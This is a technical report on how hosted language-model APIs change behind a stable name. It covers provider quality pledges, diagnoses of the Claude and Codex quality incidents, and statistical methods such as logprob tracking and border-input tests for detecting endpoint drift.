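Deprecation notices cover only a model's retirement. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get only two weeks. It may give less notice if safety or compliance concerns require it. It makes no similar promise about changes to how it serves a model before retirement.

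Retiring a model also generally prevents outsiders from repeating tests of it. OpenAI will shut down three of the four dated snapshots in the fingerprint study on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, on 14 October, and did not explain why the six-month minimum did not apply.

### Promises not to reduce quality

Many users suspect that providers serve a worse model when their servers are busy. Anthropic has denied this in three slightly different ways:

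- In early September 2025, in the notice that Willison quotes, it said that it never "intentionally" degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors".
- On 17 September 2025, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), it wrote: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."
- In April 2026 Anthropic wrote: "We never intentionally degrade our models."

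The 17 September wording is the most specific. It rules out a policy of switching to a smaller model or less precise number format at peak hours and back at night. An outsider can partly test this claim by sending the same prompts at busy and quiet times.

The statement does not rule out a permanent change that applies at all hours. A provider could move every server to an 8-bit cache to save money without making the statement false. It also does not rule out bugs, which Anthropic blamed for the complaints at the time. Load can also change individual answers through batch size and rounding, as described earlier. This does not consistently make them worse, so it is compatible with a promise about quality.

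The other two versions cover more causes, but only intentional harm. The April 2026 version also refers only to "our models", and the product around a model can get worse while the model stays the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes that spring's complaints to such product changes, including a lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code, which Anthropic chose deliberately. Anthropic can truthfully say it did not set out to degrade the model, but a user who reads the sentence as a promise about answer quality will be misled.

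All three statements also depend on what the company can measure. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2025 that its evaluations had not captured the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A provider that approves a cheaper configuration because its tests show no loss may sincerely believe that quality is unchanged. That belief can be wrong in ways that matter for safety, because average scores can stay level while refusals fall, as the experiments with quantized models showed.

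OpenAI and Google do not appear to have made a comparable public statement about demand or time of day. The closest is OpenAI's 2023 promise about pinned models, which covers changes made for any reason but only under pinned names. In another forum thread, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"*, one participant expressed the same idea, saying that API models are meant to be static, so any change is a bug. That view does not account for the deliberate changes to the inference stack that OpenAI has announced since.

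### The October 2026 speed increase

ADSLZone's *OpenAI acelera ChatGPT de golpe* (2026) reported on 5 October, citing an OpenAI employee, that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol would become up to 50% faster without users having to turn anything on. By contrast, customers have to request Ultrafast mode, which OpenAI added to the API for the two models on 29 September and 8 October.

If "50% faster" means 50% more tokens per second, the time per token falls by a third. A model that went from 60 to 90 tokens per second would finish a 3,000-token answer in about 33 seconds instead of 50. The words "up to" give only the maximum gain, so the typical gain may be smaller.

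A provider could achieve such a gain in many ways. Newer chips, smaller batches and a better draft model under the exact acceptance rule would in theory leave outputs unchanged, while a lower-precision cache or a relaxed acceptance rule would change them. Outsiders cannot infer the method from the size of the gain. An 8-bit cache alone gave a similar gain in Rane's experiment, but that is not evidence that OpenAI used one.

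OpenAI's API changelog has an entry for the GPT-5.2 speed-up in February but not for the October increase, so it has no information about the October method, weights or quality. This is possibly because the report concerned ChatGPT, which the changelog does not generally cover. An evaluator who had tested either model in ChatGPT in September would have to repeat some tests to find out whether the results still held.

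## Finding the cause of a reported drop in quality

When users complain that a hosted model has become worse, the serving stack is only one possible cause. Providers have traced such complaints to compilers, prompts, old hardware and new weights, and some complaints are probably due to chance. An investigator therefore has to establish that the model's behaviour changed before looking for the component responsible.

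### Rival explanations

Chance alone produces many sincere complaints about a popular service. Suppose a model fails at 10% of tasks, and a million people each give it 20 tasks in a week. The average user sees two failures, but about 11,000 users see six or more. Each of them has had a much worse week than usual and will find others on a forum who have too.

A model can also seem worse because users' tasks have become harder. If a coding model completes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, a programmer will see it succeed on 77.5% of tasks when half are easy, but on only 67% when a fifth are easy. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and OpenAI's Codex team reported a shift of this kind among users of the company's coding tool. Users were connecting more outside tools to it over time, while the team's tests favoured simple setups.

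The effect of fading novelty on users' opinions is harder to measure. In July 2023 Peter Welinder, then a vice-president at OpenAI, denied that GPT-4 had become less capable and suggested that people notice more faults as they use a model more heavily. Noticing more faults can explain why users' opinions of a model change, but not why the model scores lower on the same questions.

Some complaints are about speed. In the forum thread *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, a user reported that each step of a demonstration took 20 minutes after an update, up from 2. Another thread, *Codex is rapidly degrading*, contains both complaints about quality and reports that the tool hangs. A slow or overloaded server can cause delays and hangs without changing the model's answers.

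In the remaining explanations, the answers really did change. The provider may have changed the product around the model, the serving stack, or the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A model's answers can change without the model becoming less able. This distinction was central to a 2023 dispute over *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in identifying whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of the programs GPT-4 wrote that passed an automatic judge fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

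Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would therefore score 100%, and one that always answers "composite" would score zero, although neither can tell primes from composites. They also tested composite numbers and concluded that the main change was in which answer the model gave by default. The programming result is explained by the formatting marks that the June version put around its code. These display well in a chat window but stop the code from running if a program submits the whole reply.

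Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised the study. When they removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, so the newer version was better on that test. On a balanced set of primes and composites, GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, so it was doing more than guessing "prime". Part of the drop therefore remained after the correction. The revised study attributes some of it to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

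The two versions were dated snapshots with different weights, so the study is not evidence of a silent change. It does show that investigators need more than fixed prompts and a strict grader to tell whether a model's ability has fallen. Those tests show whether behaviour has changed, which matters to a customer whose software expects bare code. To measure ability, the investigator also has to grade the substance of the answers and try other wordings of the prompt.

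### The order of investigation

A sensible investigation starts with cheap comparisons that rule out many causes at once:

1. **Reproduce the problem with fixed prompts.** The investigator sends prompts with known earlier results, using the same settings, and repeats each one many times. If the scores match the old ones, then harder tasks, fading novelty and chance become more likely explanations.
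2. **Compare the API with the product.** If the product gives worse answers than direct requests to the same model, the cause is probably in the product's instructions, default settings or handling of the conversation.
3. **Split the results** by platform, model, time and account. A fault that appears on only one cloud service, or that began on a particular afternoon, leaves few changes to examine.
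4. **Test one layer at a time.** The investigator keeps everything else fixed and switches back a single component, such as the prompt template, the sampler, the kernel or the type of chip.

Outsiders can do most of the first three steps, but usually only the provider can do the fourth.

Detecting a rare fault takes many requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a tester needs about 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects 16%, 18 requests are enough. Under sticky routing, requests from one account are not independent, so the tester also has to vary accounts or sessions.

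Specific complaints are the most useful. People post every week that a model "feels dumber", so another such post is weak evidence of a fault. A handful of reports of Thai characters in the middle of an English answer is good evidence, because a working system very rarely produces them. In September 2025 Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate two bugs.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

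Those bugs were part of the best-documented serving incident so far. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought it notable because complaints of this kind often prove unfounded. He quoted an early notice in which Anthropic blamed a rollout of its inference stack for 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1. A fuller account followed on 17 September in Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which described three separate faults:

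| Fault | Models affected | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug in token selection | Haiku 3.5 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September |
| | Opus 3 (probable) | Until 12 September |
| | Sonnet 4 (possible) | Not confirmed |

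The routing error sent ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and their later messages often went to the same server because routing was sticky. Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers.

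The share of requests misrouted differed greatly between platforms. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, about a ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own service, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two customers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether Claude had got worse, each accurate for their own requests.

A fault in a performance optimization on the misconfigured TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear in that context. Some users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

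### The compiler bug

The third fault was in the step that selects the next token. Claude uses *top-p sampling*, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest. This requires ranking the tokens, and a full ranking is slow because the model is spread over many chips. Anthropic instead used *approximate top-k*, which finds the k most likely tokens quickly but can make mistakes among the least likely ones.

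The trouble began with a different bug, which Anthropic found in December 2024. Its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but the chip's vector processor works natively in 32 bits. To save time, the XLA compiler converted some operations to 32 bits and left others at 16. Operations that should have produced the same value for the highest probability could then produce different ones.

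Rounding can remove the most likely token. In a simplified example, that token has a probability of 0.702. Between 0.5 and 1, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/256, so it rounds 0.702 up to 180/256, or about 0.7031. If one operation records 0.7031 as the maximum and another searches in 32 bits for tokens that reach it, the second excludes the token because 0.702 is too low. This tiny error can have a large effect. If the sampler loses a token with probability 0.9, the others total only 0.1, so rescaling makes each ten times as likely.

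Anthropic added a workaround for the problem in December. In August 2025 its engineers traced the problem to the compiler's mixed precision, rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k, which sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

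This bug was very hard to isolate because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The code that reproduced the bug on a TPU gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic first saw the problem in Haiku 3.5, then noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution.

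Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, after finding that it was no longer too inefficient to use, and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision. It accepted a small loss of efficiency. The fix could slightly change which tokens fell within the top-p threshold, so Anthropic suggested that users might, in rare cases, want to retune top-p.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

From late August, a Sonnet 4 user could encounter the routing error, the corrupted tokens and possibly the compiler bug in the same week. Each fault had its own symptoms and affected a different share of traffic on each platform. Anthropic's engineers were looking for a single cause of reports that came from all three faults. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect the increase to that day's load-balancing change, because the change looked routine and they had no clear way to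 match complaints with recent deployments.

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried each change on a small "canary" group of users, but none of these tests caught the problem. Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes helped to hide the routing error, and the small share of affected traffic must have helped too. Even if misrouted answers had scored 20 points lower, the average score would have dropped by only 0.16 points in mid-August and 3.2 points in the worst hour. A canary group may also miss a bug that depends on batch size, because its servers may have a different load from the full service.

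Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which addresses the routing error, since a test on a correctly configured server cannot detect that users' requests are going to a different one. Anthropic promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

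Some engineers thought Anthropic was relying on the wrong kind of test. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known result. The objection is reasonable, because engineers can compare approximate top-k with exact top-k without running a language model. But Anthropic needed both kinds of test, because a unit test would have caught the bug only if it used one of the batch sizes that triggered it, and a bug that depended on neighbouring operations might have disappeared when an engineer ran the operation alone.

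### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

Users reported similar problems in March and April 2026, when Claude Code seemed forgetful, inconsistent and less intelligent. This time the inference layer was working normally, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products.

The reduction in default reasoning effort lasted from 4 March to 7 April, and Anthropic explained it in a message inside the product. In the company's tests, medium effort had been slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, so the company restored the higher default.

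A caching change on 26 March caused more confusing damage. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The cache would have expired by then, and a shorter conversation would be cheaper to process again. Because of a bug, the tool instead deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits.

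The same bug probably explains complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too fast. Each deletion changed text that prefix caching relied on, so the servers had to reprocess more of the conversation.

Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and it had passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff could test the public version and still not see the problem.

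The third change, on 16 April, was the instruction to write shorter replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic applied the one-layer-at-a-time method to the system prompt, removing one line at a time, and found the 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

An outside investigator who compared the product with the API would have quickly found which layer was at fault. The same task, sent directly to the model through the API with high effort and its full reasoning history, should have worked as before. Splitting the reports by date would then have separated the three causes, because they began weeks apart.

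Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported widespread speculation among users that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. The company told her that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but it attributed the decline to the causes in its postmortem. The two explanations overlap, because lower effort and shorter conversations both save computation, whatever the motive. In the postmortem, Anthropic gives delays and users' limits as its reasons for the changes, and there is no public evidence that it secretly substituted a weaker model.

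The outside measurements in Nolan's article are weak evidence that a change to the product lowered quality. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These scores are nearly equal and come from different models, so they do not show that anything declined that spring. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. His figure does compare quality over time, but without the tasks and settings, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the product and how much from other changes in the team's work.

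Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change. It said it would also give changes that might reduce intelligence a longer trial and a gradual rollout.

### Many small causes in Codex

Some investigations find no main cause. Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025, although OpenAI's usage and main product statistics showed no immediate sign of a problem. On 31 October, Tibo and the Codex team reported that they had found a combination of smaller issues and changes in how people used the tool, but no single large issue.

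OpenAI closely followed the order described above. It moved all its employees to the same setup as outside customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn pieces of software on for some users. This left fewer differences between requests. It also changed the tool's feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. A dedicated group then proposed causes and tested them one by one.

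To split the traffic, OpenAI's team built statistical models of whether users kept using Codex from hour to hour, based on the AI model, software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription. People stop working for many reasons, so a correlation with hardware would prove little by itself. But the team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and removed those machines.

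Other causes were in the product. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each round. OpenAI changed the procedure to avoid summarising summaries.

The team also found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model can choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug made the model produce sequences unlike its training data, and it sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. OpenAI estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Two months earlier, Claude users had seen foreign characters because of a misconfigured TPU optimization. Unexpected foreign text is good evidence of a fault near the sampler, but different faults can cause it.

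The team ruled out several possible causes. It reviewed more than 100 code changes to the Responses API and compared the raw tokens that different versions sent to the engine. The only difference was two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools, which did not affect performance. Tests also ruled out web search and two months of prompt changes.

This investigation still missed a problem. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* by Fitch, an outside developer, a security measure in the Codex command-line program had been causing trouble since a release on 1 October. It altered environment variables, the settings that one program passes to another, so commands run by Codex could behave differently from the same commands typed by the user. Instead of giving a clear error, the program silently fell back to other behaviour. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with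 benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, more than two months after OpenAI's report.

OpenAI had tested every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first affected one. But the fault appeared only in release builds and on computers with certain settings, so tests on a standard machine could easily miss it. An outsider found it by investigating the affected environment. Fitch's account is consistent with OpenAI's conclusion that there were several small causes and adds another, but it does not show how many users the fault affected.

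### Weighing the GPT-6 Astra complaints

Complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 involved a confirmed problem and a much less certain one. According to *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 财闻, Codex product lead Tibo said on 12 September that the Codex team had worked with some of the affected users and had confirmed and fixed several defects.

Three days later the technology site 快科技, in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), reported that users were still complaining and that Chinese-language users were the worst affected. It said many had been routed to weaker models, and gave a shortage of computing power and deliberate limits as possible reasons. The article relies on forum posts and includes no server logs or controlled comparison.

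Rerouting is plausible, since OpenAI had sent some Codex requests to an older model without notice in February. But a concentration of complaints among Chinese users could have other causes. OpenAI has not offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and people there often use resellers, which could substitute a cheaper model. The confirmed defects could also have affected Chinese text more than English. To distinguish between these causes, a tester could send the same tasks in both languages from one account held directly with OpenAI and save the model field of each response.

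快科技 also recommended a web page that claims to detect a substituted model. It gives the user three random challenges and analyses the replies, on the principle that each model produces characteristic patterns when asked for random numbers. This is reasonable, but the article doesn't report a false-alarm rate. If the page wrongly flagged 3% of genuine replies and 10,000 people tried it, 300 would see apparent proof of rerouting even if OpenAI had rerouted nobody. A different system prompt might also change the numbers the same model produces.

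Some users said an update to the ChatGPT and Codex app on 15 September had partly helped. An app update can change the instructions, settings or model name that the app sends, but it cannot repair a kernel on a server. If the improvement was real, part of the fault was probably in the app, although server repairs made at about the same time could also have caused the improvement. Or users may just have happened to get a few good answers.

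### The GPT-6.1 Sol incidents

OpenAI does not appear to have published a cause for the GPT-6.1 Sol incident of 27 October 2026. The first notice listed Chat Completions, Responses and Batch, three ways of sending requests through the API. A fault that affects all three is more likely to be in something they share, such as the router, the inference engine or common API software, than in the prompt of one product.

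An incident two weeks earlier, on 13 October, had a different pattern. Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's notices, lists several versions of Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode as affected. This would fit a fault in software that those products share, or in servers reserved for them. The two lists give no reason to assume that the incidents had the same cause.

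A notice that users may encounter issues with a model does not establish that the model's answers got worse. OpenAI has closed at least one such incident without saying whether they had. In its April updates to *Some users may encounter issues with GPT-5.4-C model in Codex* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had applied a mitigation and that all services recovered about two hours later, but did not say what had gone wrong. An evaluator who tested a model during such an incident should repeat the test, since the notice gives no basis for deciding which results to keep.

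## Monitoring an endpoint for changes over time

*Behavioural monitoring* means probing an endpoint repeatedly to detect changes in its output distribution. It compares the endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, so a tester needs neither the model's weights nor the provider's help. It can show that something changed, but rarely what the change was or whether it was harmful.

### The cost of repeated benchmarks

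The simplest method is to run a benchmark every day and watch the score, but detecting a small drop takes many tasks. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%, at the 5% significance level. The formula given earlier for mixed routing puts the number of independent tasks at

7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

before the change and as many after it.

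Using the same tasks in both periods reduces this number, because differences in difficulty between the two sets no longer add noise. If 6% of tasks go from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the score still falls by 3 points, but about 780 tasks are enough (7.84 × 0.09 / 0.03²). If random variation raises the share of changed outcomes from 9% to 20%, the tester needs about 1,700. The result applies only to those tasks.

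Frequent testing causes false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level gives about 18 a year even if the endpoint never changes, with a 79% chance of at least one in any 30 days. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%. But the tester would then need about 8,100 tasks in each period instead of 2,900 to detect the same drop. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a study of monitoring for machine-learning systems, found that in practice the correction reduced false alarms but often caused detectors to miss real changes.

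Few outsiders can afford to monitor an endpoint with repeated benchmarks for long. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes the DailyBench project, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days.

### Public trackers of coding agents

MarginLab's tracker for Claude Code runs 50 software problems from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark every day and also reports weekly and monthly results, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. The daily figure is too noisy to be much use. If the success rate is near 50% and the baseline is known exactly, a drop must be about 20 points or more for 50 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The margin of error is about 5 points for a week's 350 results and between 2 and 3 points for a month's.

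Users made similar criticisms in a Hacker News discussion from January 2026, which the site's front page reproduces. One called the tracker's daily significance threshold of ±14% meaningless. A co-author of SWE-bench, the original benchmark, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. At the time, the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the past month, which is more credible than any single day's result.

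Even a real drop in this tracker may not come from the model, because MarginLab runs the tasks through Claude Code. A member of the Claude Code team replied in the discussion that a fault in the tool had lasted from 26 to 28 January. Two bad days could not easily explain a month's decline, since each would have had to lower that day's score by about 60 points to bring the monthly average down by 4. The tracker would also have been exposed to the product changes that Anthropic blamed for that spring's complaints, while a tracker that called the API directly would not. Running both kinds of tracker would help to distinguish the effects of product changes from those of model changes.

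AI Stupid Level, another public tracker, tests models through their APIs. Its *How we test AI models and detect drift* explains that every four hours each model attempts seven coding tasks, seven times each, and that the site keeps the median result for each task. That is 294 attempts a day per model, but on only seven different tasks, so the site measures performance on those tasks precisely but can easily miss a decline on others. Taking the median also hides some loss of reliability. If each attempt either passes or fails, and the chance of passing drops from 90% to 70%, the median is still a pass 87% of the time.

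The site looks for lasting declines with a *Page-Hinkley detector*. Each day, the detector takes the amount by which the score falls below its running average, subtracts a tolerance of one point, and adds the result to a total. For coding and reasoning, it raises an alarm when the total climbs 30 points above its lowest value. A lasting 5-point drop adds about 4 points a day, so the alarm comes after about eight days. Ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel out. AI Stupid Level measured the detector's performance in simulations:

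| Day-to-day noise (standard deviation, points) | 3-point drop caught within 30 days | 5-point drop caught within 30 days | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 91% (median delay 18 days) | 100% (8 days) | None in 44,000 days |
| 3 | 88% (15 days) | 100% (7 days) | About 1 in 4,400 days |
| 5 | 84% (11 days) | 98% (5 days) | About 1 in 180 days |

False alarms add up across many detectors. AI Stupid Level runs 75, one for each of three test suites on each of 25 models. If all 75 had a noise level of 5 points, they would produce about 12 false alarms a month. The site therefore uses a stricter rule for its tool-use tests, whose scores vary more, but this rule catches a 3-point drop within 30 days less than half the time.

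On 8 November 2026, AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* showed that none of the 75 detectors had fired. This is evidence against a lasting drop of several points on those tests, but smaller drops, or changes that don't affect scores, could still have occurred.

AI Stupid Level runs an hourly test with two simple problems to detect sudden collapses. When the site simulated a fall from 100 to 50, the test detected it in all 22 trials, with a median delay of four hours. An earlier version raised an alarm whenever the daily average fell by 10%, without checking whether the fall was statistically significant. In September 2026 the site retracted all 446 incidents flagged by that rule.

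### Log probability tracking

Marking an answer right or wrong discards most of the information in it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use the logprobs of a single token instead, which cost far less to collect and can reveal much smaller changes. Batching and hardware make the logprobs vary between identical requests, so their method, log probability tracking, compares averages:

1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, with the logprobs of the most likely tokens. APIs typically return between 5 and 20 of these.
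2. The tester repeats the request N times in each of two periods.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, the tester gives it the lowest logprob in that response, since its true value cannot be higher.
4. For each token, the tester averages the logprobs in each period and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic S is the mean of these differences over all tokens.
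5. The tester shuffles all 2N responses into two random groups many times and recalculates S. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two tokens appear in the lists. One has an average logprob of −1.20 before and −1.26 after, and the other −2.50 before and −2.40 after, so S is (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. On an endpoint whose logprobs hardly vary, random shuffles would almost never produce a difference that large, and the tester would conclude that something had changed. On a noisier endpoint, shuffles might typically produce a difference of 0.08, in which case the tester could not conclude that.

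To measure sensitivity, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 variants of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and used ten responses from each side of every comparison.

Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The costs are for one sample an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

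| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap, so the large difference in cost is more certain than the difference in overall accuracy. Log probability tracking did much better on the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra test needed one in 16 to be removed and Model Equality Testing needed half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning, which adds small trainable matrices to the model, was hard for every method to detect because it changes the weights much less. TinyChange includes no quantized models or changes of kernel, chip or engine, so these scores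 do not directly measure how well each method detects serving changes.

The method works only if the API returns logprobs. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

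### What logprobs revealed about live endpoints

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these 37, 34 affected open-weight models.

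The rule was far less sensitive than the TinyChange test. An S of 1.0 means the average token's logprob has moved by 1, which multiplies or divides its probability by about 2.7. So although the rule flagged no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, OpenAI may still have changed its serving stack.

One of those endpoints was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, whose system fingerprint later varied widely in Ristea and Mavroudis's study. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many of the configurations served under one name may give very similar logprobs. Constant switching between configurations would also become part of the noise, so only a change in the mix of configurations would trigger an alarm.

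No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm probably had a superficial cause, because the text of the tokens from an endpoint hosted by Chutes changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

### Border inputs

Most endpoints return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for these endpoints called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). A *border input* is a prompt for which two or more next tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely.

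Suppose that only tokens A and B are likely, and let g be A's logit minus B's. At temperature T, the model picks A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)).

If the tokens are tied, p is 50%. A change to the model that raises g by 0.05 would then raise p to only 51.2% at temperature 1, but to 99.3% at temperature 0.01. If A had started two logits ahead, the model would almost always pick it at temperature 0.01 both before and after the change, so the tester would not detect the change.

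For a small change ε in g, the squared ratio of signal to noise in one response is

ε² p(1 − p) / T².

At a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially and the ratio falls to zero.

At zero temperature, the engine always picks the top token, so answers to a border input vary only because rounding noise changes which token is on top. Small shifts in g are magnified here too. If the noise in g is normally distributed, a shift of two standard deviations raises A's share from 50% to about 98%.

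To find border inputs, B3IT sends very short random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each of these 50 times to establish the usual proportion of each answer. Each later check sends five prompts three times each and compares the proportions with the reference. Several prompts are necessary because a prompt with two equally likely tokens gives the same token all three times in 25% of checks by chance. All five prompts would do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

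On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, with hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The closest earlier text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67 a year, about 30 times as much.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts and allowing some models to reason first raised the share to 78%.

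The monitoring did not cover all 131 endpoints. An earlier trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The changelog of the host Together AI corroborates one of them. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Another changelog entry may help explain two more. The trial shows that B3IT can detect a complete replacement of the model, but too few causes were confirmed to show how often the other alarms reflected harmless changes.

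A tester using B3IT may also need to find new border inputs after each alarm, because a real change can break the ties. Border inputs for one model are no more likely than other prompts to work on a different model.

### Monitoring from sampled text

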